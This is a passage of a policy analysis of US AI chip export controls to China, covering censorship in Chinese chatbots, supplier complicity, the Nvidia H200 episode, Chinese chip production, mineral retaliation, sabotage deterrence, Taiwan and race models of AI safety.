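The newsletters made little difference, but the quizzes changed the students' habits. Encouraged students who had activated the tool read the *New York Times* for an average of 5.6 minutes a week during the quizzes, and they kept reading after the quiz payments stopped. About 23% of the encouraged group later paid to renew their access. The quiz payments were so small that they would hardly have overcome a serious fear of punishment, so Chen and Yang think most students had underestimated the value of foreign news.

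According to Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, new exposure to uncensored news lowered students' reported trust in the government by 21% and made them 64% more likely to plan graduate study abroad, but no more likely to plan to protest. The news also spread slowly between students. If one read about a sensitive event, a roommate's chance of correctly answering a question about it rose by 12.7 percentage points.

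Chen and Yang calculated that Chinese censorship could survive even if many more students got free access to the uncensored internet, but that encouraging every student to use it would spread sensitive news to the whole student body. The participants were elite students, and about a quarter dropped out before the final survey, so the numbers may not apply to the whole country.

A chatbot might avoid the problem of low demand, because people already use it for other things. A student who asks for help with a history essay may learn about the 1989 protests without looking for a banned website. But a chatbot mostly answers the questions people ask, and Chen and Yang's students might not have asked about censored topics, because they did not know what they were missing.

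Chinese and American models answer questions about Chinese politics differently. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) put 145 such questions to models from both countries. DeepSeek refused to answer 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. Ryan and colleagues tested Chinese models on 200 politically sensitive images and found that the models censored pictures as well as text.

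Censorship begins before a Chinese model reaches the public. Under a national standard, developers are to exclude any source of training data with more than 5% "illegal or undesirable" content and test the finished model on at least 2,000 questions. American models are also somewhat affected, since they learn partly from Chinese text that censors have already filtered. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that American chatbots sometimes repeated the Chinese government's positions, especially when answering in Chinese.

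An exporter that wants to inform citizens should offer them its models instead of selling chips to their country's companies. A Chinese company that buys American chips still has to obey the censors, so it will use the chips to provide a larger number of censored answers. But China would probably block a foreign chatbot, so the argument is stronger for Russia, which has been less restrictive so far.

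### Whether a supplier shares the blame

Companies that sell to police states often say that the repression would have happened without them. Where this is true, a sale adds little harm, which the formula can include with a term R for the extra repression it makes possible:

U = V + w(C − R) − kP

The weight w now applies to harms as well as benefits for foreign civilians. In the earlier example of a chip with mostly military benefits, V was 4, C was 4, P was 6 and k was 0.8, so the sale broke even at w = 0.2. If R is 2, it breaks even at w = 0.4. If R is 4, the sale is not worth making at any value of w.

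An official who cites the Uyghurs as a reason to refuse a sale should therefore also count the Chinese patients who would gain from it. Many people think that helping to harm someone is worse than failing to help, and they could reasonably give R more weight than C, but they could not leave C out.

R is close to zero if the police could easily have bought the same thing elsewhere. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist, can take a job in a weapons laboratory, and if he refuses, a keener chemist will take it. If only results matter, George should accept. Williams objected that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves.

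Judging each supplier by the difference it makes can also excuse all of them when there are several. If any of three companies could supply the police, each can truthfully say that its own refusal would change nothing, although a refusal by all three would stop the sale. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz discusses a similar problem with the Allied bombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew made much difference to the city's destruction. Kutz argues that people who knowingly join a common project share responsibility for it, even if it would have gone ahead without them.

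Courts have also held suppliers responsible for crimes they knowingly aided. In 1946 a British military court sentenced Bruno Tesch and Karl Weinbacher to death for supplying Zyklon B, a pesticide, to Auschwitz. The gas had legitimate uses, and the verdict depended on whether the two men knew that the SS was using it to kill people.

By this standard, adapting software for the Xinjiang police is much harder to defend than selling general-purpose chips to an internet company. IBM told AP that any misuse of its older systems was "entirely outside of IBM's control" and that it had not contemplated such misuse "decades ago". That defence would be stronger for a sale in the 1990s than for sales to the Xinjiang police in the 2010s, when the treatment of Uyghurs was already well known.

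OpenAI's case is less clear-cut. ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Takaichi, but the user later asked it to polish a report on the same campaign. Any help with the wording would have made almost no difference, and OpenAI did not share the user's aims. The company would have been much more to blame if it had discovered what the user was doing and left the account open.

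## Whether selling creates dependence or denial creates competitors

Some supporters of chip exports argue that selling to a rival makes the exporter safer, because a rival that relies on American chips is easier to influence and slower to develop its own. Their argument has four premises:

1. Sales keep the rival's developers on the exporter's chips and software.
2. Sales take customers away from the rival's own chipmakers.
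3. The revenue pays for the exporter's research.
4. Dependence gives the exporter's government leverage.

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told CNBC in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, and David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, defended H200 sales on similar grounds. According to Wang and Delach, the two men argued that selling a chip two generations old would earn money for Nvidia and the US government while encouraging Chinese companies to build on American technology. Huang has also complained that the controls forced Nvidia to hand Huawei a market worth $50 billion, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026).

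### What ties developers to Nvidia

Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a set of tools that Nvidia has been building for nearly twenty years. A team that moves to Huawei's chips has to adapt its code to Huawei's equivalent, CANN, and deal with new bugs. This made Chinese developers heavily dependent on Nvidia. Of 103 AI models they created in 2024, 100 were trained on American hardware, according to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025).

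But companies do most of the work of switching only once. A company that has adapted its code to Huawei's chips can buy more of them without repeating that work, so with each year of controls, renewed sales could restore less of the dependence on Nvidia.

Dependence on American chips also doesn't lead to dependence on American models. AI Frontiers traces the belief that one leads to the other to the competition over 5G networks, where a country that bought Huawei's equipment also had to use its software. Nvidia chips, however, run both Chinese and American models. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's order on promoting AI exports, has acknowledged that America could end up subsidising data centres abroad that run Chinese models. Chip sales to China can therefore tie its developers to Nvidia while making them stronger competitors to OpenAI and Anthropic.

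### The H200 episode

The H200 provided a test of the argument. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government got 25% of the revenue. The government later took its share as a tariff when the chips passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan, where they are made, to China. Within a week of the announcement, Sacks told Bloomberg that China was rejecting the chips because it wanted "semiconductor independence".

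After the January rule made licences possible, China's government restricted purchases of the H200 without banning them. Wang and Delach report that it authorised 400,000 chips for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but on terms so restrictive that the companies did not place orders. Officials also considered requiring buyers to take a quota of Chinese chips with each order. The United States caused delays too. In February the State Department pushed for tighter conditions, and Reuters did not report until May that the US had approved ten Chinese buyers.

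In July, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s. According to Feng, each company would have to explain why Chinese chips would not meet its needs. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total. Officials wanted companies to use the H200s for training and Chinese chips for inference.

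ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200 deliveries in August, but most of their allowance had to stay outside mainland China. The chips were to stay in Hong Kong, which could not supply the power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. In August, Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

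By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, who had replaced Huang the week before, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this family to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. As of 5 December, Nvidia had not announced that it would resume shipments.

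Nvidia's sales figures are hard to reconcile with the estimated stockpile of 600,000 chips. Kress reported $2.4 billion of Chinese sales for the quarter ending on 25 October, which would be 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. At that price, 600,000 chips would be worth $18 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stockpile as sold, or the estimate is too high.

The halt could have several causes. The Commerce Department had filed its rule on remote access the day before, and Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Nvidia set up a board committee on export controls the same day. But China's import restrictions alone would be enough to explain it, since Nvidia had little to gain from sending more chips to a warehouse.

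Demand from Chinese companies was strong despite the restrictions. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia card that needs no special permission, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Total Chinese orders exceeded six million cards, twice what Nvidia could make for the whole world in 2027.

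These orders probably exaggerate demand, because buyers who expect only part of an order often ask for more than they need. Nvidia had told partners to expect 5–10% of what they requested, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* later put the figure at about 1%. Still, Chinese developers clearly want Nvidia's chips, as the first premise assumes. The H200 plan failed because their government would not let them become dependent again.

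By December 2025, Chinese companies had lived with controls for three years and had seen the rules change several times. The H200 episode therefore tested whether sales could restore a dependence that controls had already weakened, which is probably harder than preserving it. It doesn't show what would have happened if the United States had never restricted sales.

### The Chinese debate over buying and building

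China's official press partly accepted the main argument for buying H200s, that a shortage of compute was holding back Chinese developers. Wang and Delach cite a July 2025 *People's Daily* interview acknowledging that the Nvidia chips then available to Chinese buyers could not meet the needs of trillion-parameter models.

Opponents pointed to the sudden end of H20 sales in April 2025, after Chinese companies had built systems around that chip. After Trump approved H200 sales, the state newspaper *Economic Daily* argued that a temporary loosening could not repair the trust that erratic American policy had destroyed. Other commentators wanted to reserve the market for Chinese chipmakers, which need customers to find faults in their chips and write software for them.

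China also objected on security grounds. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20 that could let outsiders track or disable the chip. Nvidia denied that there were any, but the regulator cited proposals by some members of Congress to require chips to report their location. Those proposals were meant to stop smuggling, but they also gave China a reason to refuse legal sales.

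The opponents' remaining argument was that CUDA would lock Chinese companies in. Lutnick and Sacks hoped for this, but saying so in public made it less likely. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had found Lutnick's remarks insulting and then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

In July 2026, China settled on compromise rules under which companies could use Nvidia chips for the work that Chinese chips do worst but had to use Chinese suppliers for the rest. This allowed developers to train better models in the short term while preserving Huawei's market, though officials let in far fewer Nvidia chips than the rules permitted.

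### Whether self-reliance depends on American policy

China wanted its own chip industry long before the AI chip controls of October 2022. In 2014 it set up a national fund that raised about 139 billion yuan for the industry. Its *Made in China 2025* plan, published in 2015, set a target of producing 70% of core components and materials at home by 2025. Huawei announced its first large AI chip, the Ascend 910, in 2018.

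An earlier American ban suggests that denial can speed up such a programme without causing it. In April 2015 the US government barred Intel from selling processors to four Chinese supercomputing centres. Fourteen months later China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, then the world's fastest supercomputer, which ran on Chinese processors. Chinese engineers had been working on that family of processors for years, so the ban cannot have started the project, but it removed the main alternative, Intel's chips.

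American policy probably influenced Chinese companies more than their government. Before the controls, internet companies had little reason to choose Huawei's chips, because Nvidia's were better and Huawei competed with several of these companies in cloud computing. Once they could no longer count on Nvidia, helping a domestic supplier was in their own interest too. The government then had to do less to persuade them, although according to Wang and Delach it is also spending as much as $70 billion to support local chipmakers.

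China would therefore very likely keep pursuing self-reliance even if American policy were friendlier. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher cited by Technopolis News, thinks the Chinese government would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. But steady sales might have slowed progress towards self-reliance by giving companies less reason to cooperate. We can't tell from the H200 episode how much slower it would have been.

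### Chinese chip production

The market-research firm IDC counted the AI chips shipped to data centres in China in the first half of 2026. 凤凰网 and TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) report IDC's figures. The table's chip counts for the four smaller companies are calculated from their shares.

| Supplier | Chips shipped, January to June 2026 | Share |
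|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | about 140,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | about 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | about 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | about 60,000 | 3% |

Nvidia's shipments fell 44% from a year earlier, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000. Huang gives a much bleaker account, saying that Nvidia's market share is now effectively zero. He told the Associated Press that it was about 95% before the controls, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026).

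The two accounts may cover different products. IDC did not say which Nvidia chips it counted, or whether they included advanced ones that Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. Few of the chips can have been licensed H200s, since hardly any had arrived by July. Weaker cards and chips that came through intermediaries could make up much of the total.

Chip counts also don't show how powerful the chips are. If all 572,000 of Huawei's chips were 910Cs, they would have the processing power of about 190,000 of Nvidia's B300s. That six-month total would exceed the highest estimate Feith cited for Huawei for all of 2026, which was 160,000. Either Huawei has done better than those estimates or many of its chips were weaker models. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that Chinese suppliers had passed half of the market by July but had not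 displaced Nvidia in frontier training.

Huawei's main difficulty is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. The United States restricts its export to China, and Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reports that no Chinese maker yet produces it in volume. Huawei sells chips with memory under its own brand but has not named the source. In September it was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for its upcoming 950DT card. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that this was 20–50% more than two months earlier and attributes the increase to the cost of memory.

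Manufacturing is the other limit. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, because the Dutch government has never allowed their export to China. It instead uses older machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and spoils more chips.

Forecasts based on these limits have sometimes been too pessimistic. In December 2025, AI Frontiers cited analysts who expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026 unless it could import more memory. Its shipments instead rose by well over 50% in the first half of 2026, though it may have been using up stocks. Huawei also now plans to release the training version of its Ascend 960 three quarters early, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). It could then match the H200 in early 2027 instead of at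 the end of that year, but it admitted that it cannot make enough chips to meet demand.

This shortage weakens the second premise, that American sales would deprive Chinese chipmakers of customers. Suppose Chinese companies want three million chips in a year and Chinese factories can make two million. The first million imported chips take no sales from Chinese suppliers, because they had no more to sell. Imports could still hold down Huawei's prices, and the best engineers would spend less time improving software for its chips. But these effects are slower and smaller than the effects of losing the customers altogether.

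Controls on chipmaking tools and memory hold Huawei back more than a ban on chips does, because they make it harder for Huawei to supply the customers that a chip ban gives it. An American government that wanted to keep China dependent would therefore sell it chips but not the tools and memory needed to make them. It would also have to accept that China would gain computing power in the meantime.

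### Revenue, research and the evidence from economic studies

Chinese sales now fund only a small part of Nvidia's research. The $2.4 billion that Kress reported was about 2% of the company's revenue that quarter, based on Xinhua's figure of $115.8 billion. Nvidia's research spending rose from $7.3 billion in its 2023 financial year to $12.9 billion in 2025, despite the controls.

Nvidia also has other buyers for the same factory capacity. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the November rule on foreign data centres could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, but Kress told investors that a backlog of orders for newer chips would prevent a loss overall, Technopolis News reports. The revenue argument would be stronger if the AI boom ended and Nvidia had spare factory capacity. It is already stronger for companies that make chipmaking tools, such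 as Lam Research, one of the largest American toolmakers, which made about 40% of its sales in China in its 2024 financial year.

The best-known study of what export controls cost American suppliers is by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2024. It examined American companies whose Chinese customers the US government had added to its export-control lists. After the announcements, the suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5% more than market movements would explain, a combined loss of about $130 billion in market value. The suppliers also became less profitable and employed fewer people.

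Many of these companies stopped selling even to Chinese customers that were not on the lists, and the researchers found no sign that they made up for it with new customers in the United States or friendly countries. Nvidia has clearly done better since then. The study is a good guide to the cost of controls for an ordinary supplier, but a poor one for a company that can sell everything it makes.

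Studies of Chinese innovation have mixed results. Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei (2024) used patents to measure how far American and Chinese technology had diverged in each field. Where the two had diverged more, Chinese companies filed more patents but became less productive, and investors valued them less. One might expect this if companies work hard to reinvent what they used to buy. Patents are a weak measure of ability, though, and China has subsidised them heavily.

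The strongest evidence that denial creates competitors comes from other goods. Laura Alfaro and colleagues (2025) found that after China restricted exports of rare earths in 2010, innovation rose in the foreign industries that used them most. Réka Juhász (2018) found that when the Napoleonic Wars cut parts of France off from British cotton yarn, the regions that lost the most access built more mechanised spinning capacity and were still ahead decades later.

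But French spinners could get the machines they needed, while SMIC cannot buy the best lithography tools. None of these studies isolates the effect of the AI chip controls, so an official can't use them to work out how many months the controls have sped up or delayed Huawei's progress.

### Satellite navigation and encryption

Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. Even close allies did not want to depend on a service that Washington could switch off, so Europe built Galileo. Russia revived its own system, GLONASS, and China built BeiDou. Together they spent tens of billions of dollars.

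Better access to GPS did not stop Europe and China from building their own navigation systems. The European Union launched Galileo in 2002, two years after the United States stopped degrading the GPS signal, and China kept building BeiDou. The 2025 offer to sell H200 chips to China also did not persuade it to relax its support for Huawei. But China took 26 years to go from approving its first navigation satellites in 1994 to completing worldwide coverage in 2020, so the United States kept much of its advantage during that time.

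The comparison probably overstates how easily chip users could leave. A phone can receive signals from GPS and BeiDou at once, so adding the Chinese system requires almost nothing of the user, but a developer that moves from Nvidia to Huawei has to adapt its software.

Encryption is the usual example of export controls that failed. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition, and companies could generally export software only with short keys, often of 40 bits (about a trillion possible combinations). In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke such a key in eight days with about 120 computers. Foreign companies supplied the stronger encryption, and by 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The government had largely abandoned the controls by 2000.

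A competent programmer could write encryption software from a published description and copy it for free, but nobody can reproduce a chip factory that way. The encryption precedent is therefore a better warning about controls on model weights and published methods than about controls on chips.

### Using leverage

Dependence is only useful as leverage if the rival believes the supplier might stop selling. Suppose Chinese chips would cost a company 20 units a year more than American ones, counting slower training as well as price, and a sudden cut-off would cost it 100. If the company puts the chance of a cut-off at 10% a year, its expected annual loss is 10 and it keeps buying American chips. If a real cut-off raises its estimate to 30%, its expected loss is 30 and it switches. Even without a cut-off, it will switch once Chinese chips improve enough to bring their extra cost below 10.

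If the United States never cuts anyone off, a foreign company's estimate of the risk of losing access may fall towards zero. The company will then stay dependent but have no reason to make concessions. Actually cutting customers off, however, encourages them to leave. The threat is therefore useful to a government only while customers take it seriously but still think it unlikely. That range is narrow, and it shrinks as substitutes improve.

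China's government has reason to stop buying American chips sooner than Chinese companies do, because a cut-off would hit all of those companies at once. Alibaba therefore wants the trade more than the Chinese government does, much as Nvidia wants it more than the US government does.

The United States has used its leverage at least once. When it allowed H20 sales to China again in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal over Chinese rare earths. That may have been a gain, but the earlier cut-off of H20 sales also gave opponents of buying the H200 their best argument.

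Allies also learn from such episodes. Woodward and Rogoyski report that after the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, the French president warned that European governments could not build on systems that might be switched off overnight. Ending this dependence is difficult even for Europe, whose planned AI "gigafactories" will still run on imported chips.

Selling chips also gives the United States little leverage in an emergency. If it stopped all sales during a crisis over Taiwan, China would lose only future deliveries and perhaps repairs and software updates. Cutting off remote access to chips or models would take effect faster, which gives a rival government more reason to keep its companies from relying on such access.

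## Retaliation, the risk of war and cooperation on safety

China can also withhold materials its rival needs. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, the metals used in the strongest magnets, and produces nearly all of the world's gallium, which is used in radars and fast chips. An official deciding on a chip sale therefore has to consider how China might respond to a refusal. The official also has to consider how selling or refusing would affect the chances of a war and of an agreement on AI safety.

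### Mineral controls and the trade truce

Relaxing US chip controls would remove only some of China's reasons to retaliate. China began to require export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. On 3 December 2024, one day after the United States widened its chip controls, China banned nearly all exports of both metals to American buyers, along with antimony and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond. The timing leaves little doubt that the ban was retaliation for chip policy. But China introduced its rare-earth licences in April 2025, two days after President Trump announced new tariffs, and it widened its controls that October after a US rule extended export blacklists to companies at least half-owned by listed ones.

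The cost of a Chinese export ban varies greatly by mineral. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete ban on gallium and germanium would cut American GDP by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01%. Buyers also found ways around the 2024 ban. Reuters reported that in the five months from December 2024, the United States imported about as much antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico as in the previous three years combined. Chinese officials have trouble stopping middlemen from evading mineral controls, as American officials do with chip controls.

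A shortage of rare-earth magnets caused more disruption. In May 2025 China's magnet exports were 74% lower than a year earlier, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago car plant for a week because it had run out of them. The magnets are a tiny part of a car's price, but Ford could not finish the cars without them. Such shortages also encourage buyers to find other suppliers. That July, the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price.

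The two governments agreed on a truce in October 2025. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China promised to "effectively eliminate" its rare-earth controls and end its retaliation against American chipmakers. In return, the United States kept some tariffs suspended. It also delayed its rule on half-owned companies until November 2026, as Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* reports.

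The truce held, but by September 2026 the two sides had extended it by only two months, and US officials were complaining that rare-earth deliveries had fallen short, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). China also never lifted its ban on dual-use exports to the American military. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that only the ban on exports to other American buyers is suspended.

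So far, China has not answered every US chip restriction with a mineral restriction. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the November 2026 US rule on remote access to chips, China Money Network reports. But on 24 November, eight days after the US Commerce Department filed the rule, the ministry extended the suspension of the ban on gallium and the other materials until 27 January 2027 (Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026)). China may still respond after the truce expires on 10 January.

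An official can add the risk of retaliation to the earlier formula. Suppose refusing a sale raises the chance of a mineral cut-off from 10% to 15%, and a cut-off would mean a loss of 40 units for the exporter. Refusing then adds an expected loss of 2 units, so a chip sale worth −0.8 on other grounds becomes worth making. But an exporter that gives in to such threats will probably receive more of them. Building up mineral stocks and finding alternative suppliers reduces the loss from a cut-off, whether or not the sale goes ahead.

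### Sabotage by a rival that falls behind

China could also respond to a widening gap by attacking American AI projects. This argument appears in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state has a strong reason to stop a rival that is about to build superintelligence. The rival may keep control of the system and gain a permanent military advantage, perhaps including a way to disable other countries' nuclear weapons, or it may lose control, which could be a catastrophe for everyone. The threatened state could begin with espionage and covert tampering, then move on to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on power stations and data centres. Since every major power can do some of this, they expect each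 to hold back from a bid for dominance. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

A very large lead may be dangerous to the country that has it. Suppose China thinks an American project has a 10% chance of giving the United States lasting dominance, which would do China 1,000 units of harm, and that sabotage would work 30% of the time. The expected benefit of sabotage is then 30 units. If the attack and the American response would do China 50 units of harm, it will not attack. If the chance of American dominance rises to 20%, the benefit rises to 60 units and China will attack. Selling chips to China could lower its estimate of that chance again. But if China nearly caught up, the United States would have a similar motive for sabotage.

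Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to track AI chips closely, mainly to keep them from terrorists and rogue states, and they do not conclude that the United States should sell freely. They also suggest building data centres far from cities so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work as reliably as nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is easy to see, but an advance in AI may consist of a few pages of code. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in 2025 that spies could miss a real breakthrough, or mistake an ordinary model for one, which might lead a state to start a needless conflict. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, also questioned the comparison that year, because nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, while mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) requires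 a state to strike first, before it can be sure what its rival is building.

Sabotage may also delay a rival only briefly. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. An AI developer can keep copies of its model in several places, although a bombed data centre would be harder to replace. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to the critics that deterrence does not have to be perfect, because even a moderate risk of losing an expensive project may make a government cautious.

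States have sometimes held back even when they had a motive and the means. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme and asked whether the Soviet Union would help. The Soviets were not interested, President Johnson decided against acting alone, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

China's motive would also depend on whether its leaders believe superintelligence is near. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, by a participant in unofficial talks between the two countries, reports that in spring 2026 Chinese policymakers were still focused on practical matters such as chip restrictions and content rules. A government with those priorities is unlikely to bomb a data centre, but it could change its mind quickly if models kept improving as they have this year.

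### Taiwan

Factories in Taiwan make about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and China claims the island as its territory. Some people think China's need for these chips helps protect Taiwan, since an invasion would probably wreck the factories or cut them off from the foreign machines, materials and engineers they rely on. On this view, export controls weaken that protection, because China has less to lose from an invasion if it already cannot buy the factories' best chips.

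Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, made a version of this argument in 2025. He wanted the United States to let China buy chips made in Taiwan but tighten controls on chipmaking tools, so that China would keep depending on Taiwan.

Thompson's case is stronger when China's losses are compared with America's. The United States is adding far more AI computing power than China, and it depends heavily on Taiwan for the chips. If the Taiwanese factories stopped, American developers would lose most of their supply of new chips, while Chinese developers would lose much less. A Chinese leader who feared American dominance in AI might therefore see some benefit in a blockade, even if China never captured a working factory. This incentive will shrink as more chip production moves to the United States.

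Those who think chip access makes little difference to whether China attacks Taiwan point out that the Communist Party has wanted to take the island since 1949, when it had no chip factories. David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations (not the Trump adviser of the same name) argued in 2023 that Chinese leaders would base the decision mainly on politics and on whether they expected to win.

The likely costs of a war support him. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cut China's GDP by 16.7% in the first year, or roughly $3 trillion. Huang put the Chinese market that Nvidia lost at $50 billion, less than 2% of that amount. Even if the chips were worth five times their price to China, losing them would add little to the cost of war. China also still buys many Taiwanese chips for phones, cars and other products that American rules do not cover.

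Chip sales are therefore unlikely to decide whether China attacks, but they might matter if its leaders were almost evenly divided. Even if refusing to sell raised the yearly chance of war by only a tenth of a percentage point, the expected cost to the United States alone would be about $2 billion a year, based on Bloomberg's estimate that such a war would cut US GDP by 6.7%. Nobody can measure the effect that precisely, and selling chips could raise the chance of war by more if it strengthened China's army.

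### The race model

A race could also be dangerous without any attack, if each side neglects safety in order to finish first. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed this problem in *Racing to the precipice*, first published in 2013. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system, using these variables:

- c is a team's capability, which it draws at random between 0 and μ. A large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
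- s is the safety level it chooses, from 0 to 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins.
- 1 − s, for the winning team, is the chance that its system causes a disaster that ruins everyone.
- e is enmity, from 0 to 1. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 after a disaster. At e = 1 it minds losing as much as a disaster.

The result for a leader and a follower is simple if both know each other's capability. Call the leader's advantage Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the follower has to reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of winning safely and also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking is better for the follower whenever s is above Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses the highest level at which the follower will not try:

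s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e

The table uses invented values to show the chance of disaster, 1 − s.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Enmity 0.8 | Enmity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 50% |

In this model, exports that narrow the lead make both sides cut safety. At an enmity of 0.8, halving the lead from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers the leader's safety from 0.5 to 0.25 and the follower's from 0.1 to 0.05. But lower enmity is just as valuable as a larger lead. If refusing a sale keeps the lead at 0.4 but doubles enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the chance of disaster is 50%, the same as if the sale had halved the lead and left enmity at 0.4.

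The race generally becomes more dangerous when teams are added and, more surprisingly, when teams know more about capabilities. If no team knows any capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of s = μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and both μ and e at 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance averages 67%, because the race is often close and the teams know when it is. Better intelligence could therefore make a race riskier, although it would also help prevent the mistaken attacks that worry critics of MAIM.

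The model assumes one race with one winner. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) disputes that any country can win such a race. It argues that AI capabilities spread so fast that a country that sacrifices safety for speed gains only a few months' advantage. The evidence on Chinese models broadly supports this argument, though a few months could matter much more if AI starts to automate its own development.

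American developers also race one another. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days under pressure from competitors including Google, Meta and xAI. A ban on chip sales to China would not have slowed any of those competitors, but it could remove one excuse for opposing safety rules. In September 2026 President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

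### Whether denial destroys trust

The United States and China could escape the race by agreeing on safety rules, but critics of export controls say the controls make such an agreement impossible. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese analysts agree. They ask why China should believe that American safety proposals are about safety when the United States treats it as an adversary and keeps tightening limits on its compute. Some think Washington offers to negotiate when its lead is small and uses pressure when its lead is large. They also doubt that Congress or the next president would keep an American promise.

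At the first official talks on AI between the United States and China, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans wanted to discuss misuse and the Chinese delegation criticised the chip restrictions. Two months later, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. The Chinese government is willing to give up safety talks to protest over other disputes.

Denying a rival frontier AI can also give it a reason to talk. The Stanford project DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* includes the argument that China worries about powerful American cyber models that it cannot use but that could be used to attack its networks. A shared code of practice on misuse would give it some protection. If China had equally good models, it would need American promises less, but it would also have more to offer in exchange.

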